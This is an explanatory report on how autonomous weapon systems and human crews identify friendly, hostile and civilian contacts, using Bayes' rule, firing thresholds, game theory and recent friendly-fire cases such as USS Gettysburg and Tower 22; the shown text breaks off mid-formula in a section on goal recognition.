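# Autonomous military systems facing disguised units and rival machines with secret decision rules: risks of misidentification and escalation

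## Machines, soldiers and civilians in one contested area

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. To do that safely, it has to sort its contacts (objects its sensors have detected and are following) into friendly, hostile, neutral and civilian. Armed forces call this combat identification, and human crews have made lethal mistakes at it ever since their weapons could reach farther than they could see. The problem is harder for machines because opponents disguise some of the units they send, and some units now run on software whose decision rules are secret. A misidentification can kill civilians or an allied crew, or start a fight between two states that neither government chose.

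### Who chooses the target

Manufacturers, ministries and journalists use "autonomous" loosely. A drone that can fly itself home may get the same label as one that chooses whom to kill. Asking what happens if the person in charge does nothing helps to distinguish such systems.

In a remotely piloted system, a pilot watches video from the drone, steers it and decides whether to strike. Much of the war in Ukraine is still fought this way. A photograph published with *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) shows a Ukrainian soldier steering an interceptor drone by remote control on 1 September 2026.

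Human-supervised systems do more of the work themselves while a person watches. Some attack only if the supervisor approves, while others attack unless the supervisor overrides them. If the supervisor is inattentive or disconnected, only the override type will attack. The US Department of Defense counts that type as autonomous weapons, in a definition quoted and discussed in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026). In a test of the approval type at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026, one operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Prus in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and the drones handled the flying, according to the maker's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in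 U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

At the extreme, nobody supervises the weapon, or nobody can reach it any more. Such weapons are old. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard definition includes landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. A landmine is triggered by weight and a radar-homing missile by radio emissions, but the newer systems respond to camera images, so they can attack, and mistake for a target, a much wider range of things.

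### Why jamming pushes forces toward autonomy

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot and on satellite signals for its position. Jamming drowns out these signals by broadcasting strong radio energy on the same frequencies. For *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers. They described portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in its last seconds of flight. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jamming also cut the link.

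Software gets round this by letting the pilot choose the target earlier. In what Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation, the pilot finds a target on the video feed while the drone is still outside the jammed zone and flips a switch. From then on, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone into it. Target recognition works at about a kilometre on average in combat, so the drone can lock on well before it enters a jammed zone with a 300-metre radius. CSIS reports that success rates rise from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures come partly from companies that sell the modules and are best treated as rough. An army short of soldiers would find even half that gain hard to turn down.

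Militaries have other ways to counter jamming, though. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio signal to jam and a person stays in control for as far as the cable reaches. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's long-range Geran drones can steer by comparing the ground with stored map images. This lets them navigate without satellite signals but doesn't change how their targets are chosen.

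Losing the link is hardest to handle when nobody has seen the target yet. The drone can then abort, fly to fixed coordinates, or look for a target by itself. Fixed coordinates are useless if the target has moved, and a commander whose opponent jams every day would lose many missions by aborting. This creates the pressure to let machines choose targets. A drone that needs no link can also fly without transmitting, so the defender has no radio signal from it to detect.

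### What forces have fielded or tested by late 2026

Last-mile navigation is the autonomous function in wide use. A person chooses the target and the machine completes the attack, so this falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system. When CSIS conducted its interviews, full autonomy was, by its account, absent from the battlefield in Ukraine. Reports published in 2026 indicate that this is no longer true.

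The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no person made the final choice. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and about six flew together without transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, and unencrypted code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. They think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone itself picks out an object such as a propane tank. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that one drone hit a wall and its debris killed the three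 civilians.

The evidence that the drone chose its own target comes from investigators on one side of the war. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, but their article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the three Ukrainians. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia chips the best proof so far that Russia is experimenting with AI, which is a weaker claim than that a machine chose this target. Still, it is hard to explain a drone with a camera, a target-recognition program and no way to receive a pilot's commands unless the machine chose the target. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

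Ukraine may have used autonomous drones to kill soldiers as early as mid-2024. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that around then, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this, and the only source is Kokhanovskyy, who works in the industry. Ukrainian soldiers say that people still make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). Yet the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Russia hit Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reports that some Russian designs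 can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

Outside the war, the clearest demonstration of a drone choosing its own target was in Sweden in January 2026, though news of it spread only in September. A small BAE Systems drone running software from the company Scaleout flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and started the run, and a standby pilot had a live link throughout but never used it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). The drone also relied on a map that a person had drawn, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

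Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a choice works, using a system the company tested on a different airframe in similar conditions. An image-recognition model labels each object in view and gives each label a confidence score. The software then estimates the object's distance by comparing its apparent size with the known size of that type of vehicle, and averages repeated estimates until the position is accurate to within one or two metres. A weighted formula scores every detection, and the highest-scoring one becomes the target. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the target's last known position and looks again.

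This design has two weaknesses. The distance estimate uses the label, so a wrong label also makes the software misjudge where the object is. The ranking finds only the best candidate in view, which may not be good enough to attack, so people have to set a threshold in advance for situations they have not seen. InternetUA's account mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles on the Swedish range, so the strike gives little idea of how the software would handle either.

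### An invented strait

Suppose Country A guards a narrow strait that Country B also claims. The two are not at war, but each expects the other to test it. A patrols with uncrewed armed boats and shore-launched interceptor drones. An officer supervises them and can override an attack while the radio link holds. When B jams the link, the boats and drones keep operating under the rules A loaded into them.

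| Party | What it has in the strait | What makes it hard to identify or predict |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | Autonomous patrol boats and interceptor drones | Under jamming, nobody can correct them |
| Country C, A's ally | Crewed aircraft | Radio equipment fails, and pilots sometimes switch it off |
| Country B | Drones, some armed and some carrying only cameras | Both types look alike, and B keeps their software secret |
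| Fishing crews | Boats that cross every day | Nearly all are ordinary civilians, but a few boats carry B's launchers |

A's interceptors are similar to systems that armies can already buy. The Latvian company Origin Robotics has begun delivering its BLAZE interceptor to Latvia, Belgium and Estonia, and BATTLESPACE Updates' *Unmanned Systems Update* (2026) describes it as fully autonomous. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The patrol boats are more speculative, since CSIS listed autonomy at sea among the remaining challenges.

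A's patrol boats can make several kinds of error. If a boat fires on one of C's aircraft, it kills an allied crew, which is friendly fire, and A may lose the alliance. If it fires on an ordinary fishing boat, it kills civilians. If it shoots down one of B's camera drones, it destroys only a cheap machine, but B's government may treat the loss as an attack and retaliate. If it holds fire, an armed drone or a hidden launcher may sink it, and enough such losses would open the strait. No software setting prevents all of these errors, because making the boats quicker to fire reduces their losses but kills more of the wrong people.

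### What a clue is worth

A's sensors deliver clues, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a clue with what one knew beforehand. Its handiest form uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

**odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

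If a family dog barks at 80 percent of strangers who come to the door and 10 percent of family members, the likelihood ratio of a bark is 80/10, or 8. If one arrival in ten is a stranger, the odds of a stranger are 1 to 9 before a bark and 8 to 9 after it, a probability of 8/17, or about 47 percent. In 100 arrivals, the dog barks at 8 of the 10 strangers and 9 of the 90 family members. Although the dog is quite a good detector, a bark still means family slightly more often than not, because the base rate, the share of all arrivals who are strangers, is low.

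A second clue multiplies the odds again. If an unfamiliar car outside is five times as likely with a stranger at the door as with a relative, the odds of a stranger rise to 40 to 9, or about 82 percent. This works only if the second clue carries information of its own. A neighbour's dog that barks whenever it hears the first dog adds none.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

Bayes' rule is suited to things that do not react to being watched. B does react, so analyzing its behavior calls for game theory. A game specifies the players, what each can do and know, and how much each values every possible outcome. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that might come up. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

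An equilibrium need not be a good result. When a whole concert audience is standing, nobody gains by sitting down alone, although everyone would see just as well if they all sat. Two states whose machines fire early can be stuck in the same way, since neither gains by making only its own machines wait, even though both would be better off if both sides waited.

The software in an autonomous weapon is close to a strategy in this sense, because its builders decide in advance how it will respond to what it detects. Since B keeps its rules secret, A has to guess B's strategy when choosing its own.

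### The questions A's machines face

For each contact in the strait, A's software has to settle five questions, even if its designers never wrote them down as such.

- **Whose is it?** A's boats can send a coded radio challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), that friendly equipment answers. A fishing boat has nothing to answer with, and neither does one of C's aircraft with a broken set.
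- **What will it do?** One of B's drones heading straight for a patrol boat may be about to photograph it or about to hit it, and for most of the approach the two flights look identical.
- **Is it what it seems?** B gains from putting launchers on fishing boats only as long as those boats pass for ordinary ones.
- **How does it decide?** A can watch how B's drones behave, but a software update can make last week's observations worthless without changing anything on the outside.
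- **How will it interpret A's reply?** A may mean a close pass by an interceptor as a warning, while B's software classes it as an attack and answers within a second. If A's software then answers that, the result could be a flash war, a clash that automatic responses drive upward before people on either side can stop it.

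## Identifying who a contact belongs to

Armed forces identify a contact by collecting clues until a person or program has enough evidence to label it. Any clue can be missing or wrong. In the best-documented recent misidentification, aboard the US cruiser Gettysburg, several were missing or wrong on the same night.

### From a radar echo to a label

Identification starts with a track. A radar picks up echoes from an object, and software combines them into a moving point with a position, speed and height. At this stage nobody knows whose object it is.

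The quickest way to identify a contact is an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code. Western forces change the codes at set times, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), so an enemy can't reuse a reply recorded the day before. A correct reply is good evidence that the contact is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An allied jet with a working transponder gives no valid reply if its crew loaded the wrong code, and every friendly aircraft in range seems silent if the challenging ship's receiver is broken.

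Shared data links offer a second check. On Link 16, an encrypted radio network, aircraft and ships report their own positions and pass on what their radars detect. A crew can compare an unidentified track with the positions that friendly aircraft report. If the link drops out, those positions go out of date within seconds, because a fast jet covers more than 200 metres a second. Allies whose equipment does not connect to the network do not appear on it.

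Without either radio method, the crew has to judge the contact by its appearance and behavior. The size of its radar echo, the radio signals it gives off, a camera image and its speed all help. A flight plan also helps the crews who received it, since friendly aircraft usually have orders to return by a certain route and height. But different contacts can look alike. For example, a jet coming in to land on an aircraft carrier and a missile aimed at the carrier are both heading for the ship. An opponent can also imitate many of these signs.

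Software then compares times and positions to work out whether an echo, an IFF reply and a Link 16 report come from the same object, and merges those that do. If the positions disagree too much, the software can record one aircraft as two tracks, one with a friendly reply and one without. Each track gets a single label, such as friendly, hostile or unknown. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell whether "unknown" means that the contact ignored a challenge, that nobody challenged it, or that the equipment was not working.

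Small drones often carry no IFF because a transponder adds weight, uses power and may cost more than the drone. It also contains secret codes that an enemy could recover from a wreck, and its replies can reveal the drone's position. Forces therefore tend to recognise their own small drones by where they expect them to be, which gets harder as more units launch them. In the invented strait, A's interceptor drones and B's armed drones might both lack IFF.

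### Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Suppose 1 percent of the contacts in the strait are hostile. A's software flags 95 percent of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 contacts, it would flag 95 hostile ones and 198 others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
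| Friendly, neutral or civilian | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All contacts | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32 percent, are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, 95/2 = 47.5, gives odds of 47.5 to 99 after it.

Detecting more of the attackers would barely help. Even if the software caught all 100, only 34 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because harmless contacts far outnumber attackers. For 90 percent of alarms to be correct, A would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.11 percent, or roughly 1 in 940 harmless contacts.

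A second sensor is usually an easier way to achieve this. If a camera program with the same accuracy also flags the contact, and its errors are independent of the first program's, the odds become 47.5 × 47.5 to 99, a probability of about 96 percent. Two programs trained on the same pictures would fall well short of that because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The base rate can also change within an hour. During a raid in which 30 percent of contacts are hostile, the same alarm is right about 95 percent of the time. When the raid ends and the share falls back to 1 percent, the alarm is again right only 32 percent of the time. A crew that still thinks it is under attack will trust its alarms far too much.

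Image-recognition software can contain a version of this mistake. If half of its training pictures showed hostile craft, its confidence scores reflect a base rate of 50 percent. A contact in the strait that is 32 percent likely to be hostile, given the evidence, would then get a score of about 98 percent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the real base rate, but that rate is hard to know where the opponent decides how many attackers to send.

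### When to fire

Whether a 32 percent chance justifies firing depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to shoot at a real attacker. A shot is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so firing costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. Holding fire costs *p* × *M*. Firing is the better choice when

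(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *W* to both sides gives *W* < *p* × (*W* + *M*), and therefore:

**fire when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)**

Suppose A regards sinking a fishing boat as nine times as bad as losing one of its uncrewed patrol boats. A should then fire only if the contact is at least 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, likely to be an attacker, and a single alarm raises the probability to only about one in three. Now suppose the patrol boat is protecting a crowded troopship, and letting an attacker through would be 19 times as bad as shooting the wrong target. The threshold drops to 5 percent, and A should fire on the same alarm even though two out of three such shots will hit the wrong target. A single alarm is enough to justify firing when letting an attacker through is more than about twice as bad as shooting the wrong target.

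Uncrewed boats have an advantage here because they have nobody aboard to protect. Their owner can set a high threshold for treating a contact as hostile and accept losing a boat now and then. A government may not do this if its boats are expensive or if losing a few would open the strait.

The formula assumes that A must fire immediately or not at all, although a boat may have time to send a radio warning or take a closer look. It also treats each contact separately, although shooting down a second allied aircraft in a month could do much more political damage than shooting down the first. People must also assign values to *W* and *M*. The captain of a crewed ship can revise these during the encounter, but an autonomous weapon under jamming has to use the values people chose before it set out.

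### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025.

The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. But it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships and had rejoined them in the Red Sea three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew also did not help plan the air strikes that the group launched that evening against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

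The USS Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. Old IFF replies stayed on the screen, some encrypted replies did not appear, and others did not match the ships' shared radar picture. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account of an average of 11 breakdowns a day. Link 16 had also deteriorated, and on the evening of the strikes it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Marine Corps Times.

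The Houthis answered the air strikes sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors with concerns. Later, as the jets were returning to the carrier, a new shift took over in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls the weapons. The new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble too.

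The crew of the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Two jets still in the air showed up as unknown, and the crew took them for cruise missiles. The ship fired one missile at each within about a minute. The two aviators in the first jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew lit their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle until the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

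People outside the ship noticed the mistake before anyone stopped it. The strike group's legal officer saw friendly markings on a track that the crew had labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order would have come too late for the first jet but might have prevented the second launch.

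An example with invented numbers shows why the unreported IFF fault was so dangerous. Suppose one in five unlabelled contacts approaching the ship was a missile and the rest were friendly jets. Missiles never reply to a challenge. If the IFF works, a friendly jet seems silent only 2 percent of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 100/2 = 50. This raises the odds of a missile from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 93 percent. If the IFF is faulty and misses half of all friendly replies, the ratio is only 2 and the probability is 33 percent. The symbol on the screen is the same in both cases, so an operator who doesn't know about the fault will be far too sure that the contact is a missile.

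Even a 33 percent chance of a real missile could have been enough to fire, because it might have hit a carrier with thousands of people aboard. The case against the captain rests on the other information his team could have used. The Washington Times cites "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Investigators concluded that the captain had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

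How much of this was technical depends partly on which Navy account one reads. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human or organisational causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and too little cohesion in the group. But officers who briefed reporters said the IFF software problem existed across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to fix the ships' combat system. The captain left in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour.

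### Kuwait, Hormuz and the Patriot cases

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All six aviators survived. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a missile battery on the ground. Officials soon told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. A video that The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) considers genuine shows the Kuwaiti jet close enough to one of the F-15Es for both to appear in the same frame.

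The normal procedure should have prevented this. A former US fighter pilot explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that a pilot first challenges the contact by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, flies close enough to identify it by eye. It is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF on, but the former pilot said that flying without it would not have justified the shots, since the jets showed no sign of attacking.

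Part of the explanation may be that the pilot expected Iranian aircraft. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. The War Zone finds it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times at close range, but a single mistake could explain all three shots. A pilot who has wrongly decided that a formation is Iranian has a reason to shoot at every aircraft in it. Pilots can also misidentify aircraft by eye, as two American F-15 pilots did in 1994 when they shot down a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed 26 people.

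No final explanation has appeared for the loss of three US F-15Es to friendly fire. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) wrote in late September that the public still did not know everything that led to the misidentification. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as friendly-fire losses and gives no cause.

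Even less is public about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US Central Command's preliminary finding is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships in the area. The Pentagon has announced that it will say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". A US official confirmed to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, that American forces had fired on the jet. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether they hit it. The pilot is in good condition, and the full investigation continues.

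The cases most relevant to automation are older. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) recounts how US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computer classifies what its radar detects, and it classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed the classification and fired, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry later concluded that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It also found problems with the battery's IFF codes and thought that the Tornado's own transponder had probably failed. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot crew mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and killed its pilot.

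People took part in the decision in both Patriot cases, but they had little to check the computer against. A crew that sees only the computer's label adds no independent evidence by agreeing with it, so in Bayesian terms the crew's agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### A missed drone and a misidentified school

Holding fire can also be deadly. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, two US officials said the defenders might have confused the attack drone with an American drone returning to the base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

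The final Army investigation found instead that the crew never assessed the attacking drone, according to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a redacted copy. At about 5:31 a.m. an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, approaching from the south, while the watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Four minutes later the unknown object exploded in the living quarters. Crew members told investigators that they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or judged too far away to matter.

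Some of the causes were decisions by Army commanders, who had turned down the base's requests for a better radar and a system that could shoot down drones. The base's existing radars could not classify an object as a drone. But the crew had received a warning about 90 minutes earlier that militias were talking about an attack, and the crew could have told everyone to take cover.

The threshold formula also works for that order, with different harms to weigh. A false alarm would have sent about 350 people to the bunkers. If a missed attack is 500 times as bad as that, the order makes sense whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. The probability was surely higher than that when an unidentified object was flying toward the base after a specific warning. Frequent false alarms would do increasing harm, since people stop running to the bunkers, but the threshold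 for the order could be well above 0.2 percent and still be far below the certainty that a crew might want before firing a missile.

Identification can also fail when every sensor works. On 28 February 2026, a US Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. The building had once been part of the military base next door, and officers prepared the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings described by The New York Times (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems did not communicate. To save time, officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old data, according to CNN's sources, cited in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*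 (The New Arab, 2026). Much of the public criticism focused on Maven, the targeting software made by the American company Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor) blame people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

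### Could better automation have prevented these errors?

Most of the cases involve both technical and human failures, and the help automation could have offered varies. The last column below is a judgement about what was feasible, since nobody has rerun these events with different software.

| Case | Technical failure | Human failure | Automation that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg | IFF and Link 16 faults, reduced radar coverage | Crew did not pass on the faults, captain misjudged the evidence, cease-fire order came late | A display that discounts IFF silence while the set is faulty |
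| Kuwait and Hormuz | Not public | Mistaken shots, for reasons not yet public | Too early to judge |
| Patriot, 2003 | Computer labelled aircraft as missiles | Crews relied on the label | Narrower criteria and a second, independent check |
| Tower 22 | Radar could not classify drones | Nobody assessed the unknown contact | An alarm for any approaching contact that nobody has assessed |
| Minab | Outdated records, unconnected systems | Officials reportedly ignored warnings | A block on the strike until someone rechecks the site |

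The best argument for giving machines a larger role is that crews get tired and distracted. Investigators cited "cumulative exhaustion" at Tower 22, where the night shift lasted 12 hours until the Army cut it to eight after the attack. Crews in the Truman's group often worked on little sleep. Software can follow a landing drone and an unknown one at the same time, and it can keep track of a broken IFF set across shift changes. It can also apply the same base rate and threshold at any hour. For routine contacts with working sensors, a well-tested program would very likely outperform an exhausted crew.

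Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts much of this. He writes that autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal conditions. But he objects that they can fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and that an autonomous weapon can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it. In the worst case, it keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type do the same.

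The Gettysburg incident partly supports that worry. The ship fired two missiles in about a minute. At that rate, an automatic system that kept the same wrong labels could have fired about ten during the five minutes without a cease-fire order, if there had been enough jets to target. Other ships had the same IFF software problem. Their crews could still interpret the bad data differently, but twenty patrol boats running identical software would probably all make the same mistake. Whether a human supervisor could intervene in time depends on the speed of the clash.

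The accidents alone cannot show whether machines or crews identify contacts more accurately, because they include crews' failures but not the many contacts crews identified correctly. A fair comparison would test both on the same contacts, including friendly aircraft with dead transponders and a ship with a faulty receiver.

The test would also have to be large. If a program makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the strait software had reached the false-alarm rate of 1 in 940, A would need to test it on about 2,800 harmless contacts without a single false alarm. A test range could supply that many, but the result would apply to the strait only if the range's traffic resembled the strait's, including its broken equipment and odd behaviour.

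For now, the evidence is better for software that warns people or holds back a shot than for software that fires by itself. At Gettysburg, Tower 22 and Minab, a warning or a block could have helped, but there was none. A program that stops a ship from firing whenever its IFF is faulty would also let some real missiles through. But a warning that an operator can check does little harm when it is wrong, so it can be useful at a level of accuracy that would be unacceptable in a weapon.

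## Inferring what a contact intends

Once A's software has correctly identified a drone as B's, it still has to work out what the drone could do (its capability) and what it is about to do (its intention). Capability is uncertain in the strait because B's armed drones look like its camera drones. Intention is also uncertain, because the drone may be inspecting the patrol boat, flying close to see how A's machines react, straying because of a fault, or attacking.

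A contact's capability may not show its intention. An armed drone may be flying home, and one without a warhead can still ram a boat. Intention can also change in flight. If B has programmed a drone to take pictures and to strike only if a radar locks on to it, whether it attacks depends on what A does next.

### When the rules allow firing first

Rules of engagement are the orders that define when a unit may use force. The US rules, set out in *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), allow a commander to fire in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so a commander who detects it may fire first.

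The test depends heavily on the word "imminent", which commanders judge from all the facts they know at the time. The handbook adds that it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders should try to calm the situation if time permits, but they aren't required to. Once the US government has declared a force hostile, units may attack its members on sight unless they are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight, so the problem is again identification. A and B are not at war, so A's boats have to judge conduct.

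Soldiers often misjudge hostile intent. These mistakes have endangered civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to PHAP, an association of humanitarian workers that hosted a briefing on the subject. Allies also interpret self-defence differently. Gaston (2017) writes that most European states base it on domestic law, which can leave their soldiers less room to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. If A and C patrolled the strait together, one of them might fire on a drone that the other would let pass.

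A programmer cannot program a patrol boat with "all the facts", so someone has to turn the rule into distances, speeds and a probability threshold. Someone also has to decide whether an uncrewed boat should have the same right to fire first as a ship with a crew of 300.

### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

Computer scientists call the technical version of this problem goal recognition. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines the program's inputs as a model of what the other party can do, a list of goals it might have and a sequence of observations. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) adds a prior probability for each goal and defines the output as a probability for each goal. Some researchers call the method inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it, while a goal recogniser starts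 with the actions and scores each goal by how well it predicts them.

Suppose 10,000 of B's drones come near A's boats over some period, and 5 percent of them are attacking. The table shows them through two observations. All the numbers are invented.

| B's goal | All flights | Fly straight at the boat | Then dive at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 6,000 | 3,900 | 39 |
| Probe | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75 |
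| Stray | 1,500 | 300 | 0 |
| Attack | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| **Share that are attacks** | **5%** | **7%** | **80%** |

A straight approach is weak evidence of an attack, because 90 percent of attackers make one and so do 60 percent of harmless drones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 1.5:19, a probability of about 7 percent. The final dive is much stronger evidence. Among drones on a straight approach, every attacker dives but only 2 percent of the harmless ones do, so the likelihood ratio is 50 and the odds rise to 75:19, a probability of about 80 percent.

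Of the 114 harmless drones that dive, 75 are probes. B can send more probes at any time, so it controls much of A's false-alarm rate.

*Anticipatory Counterplanning* assumes that all goals are equally likely, which is a reasonable simplification for testing an algorithm. In the strait, giving each of the four goals a starting probability of 25 percent would raise the estimated probability that a contact making a straight approach intends to attack from 7 percent to 36 percent.

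The percentages in the table have to come from somewhere, and A will have few recordings of real attacks. One solution is to assume that the other party is economical. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes how to compare two costs for each goal: the cheapest plan that includes the observed behaviour, and the cheapest plan of all. If the behaviour is a long detour on the way to a goal, that goal is unlikely. In a standard version of the formula,

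**likelihood of the behaviour under a goal ∝ e^(−β × extra cost)**

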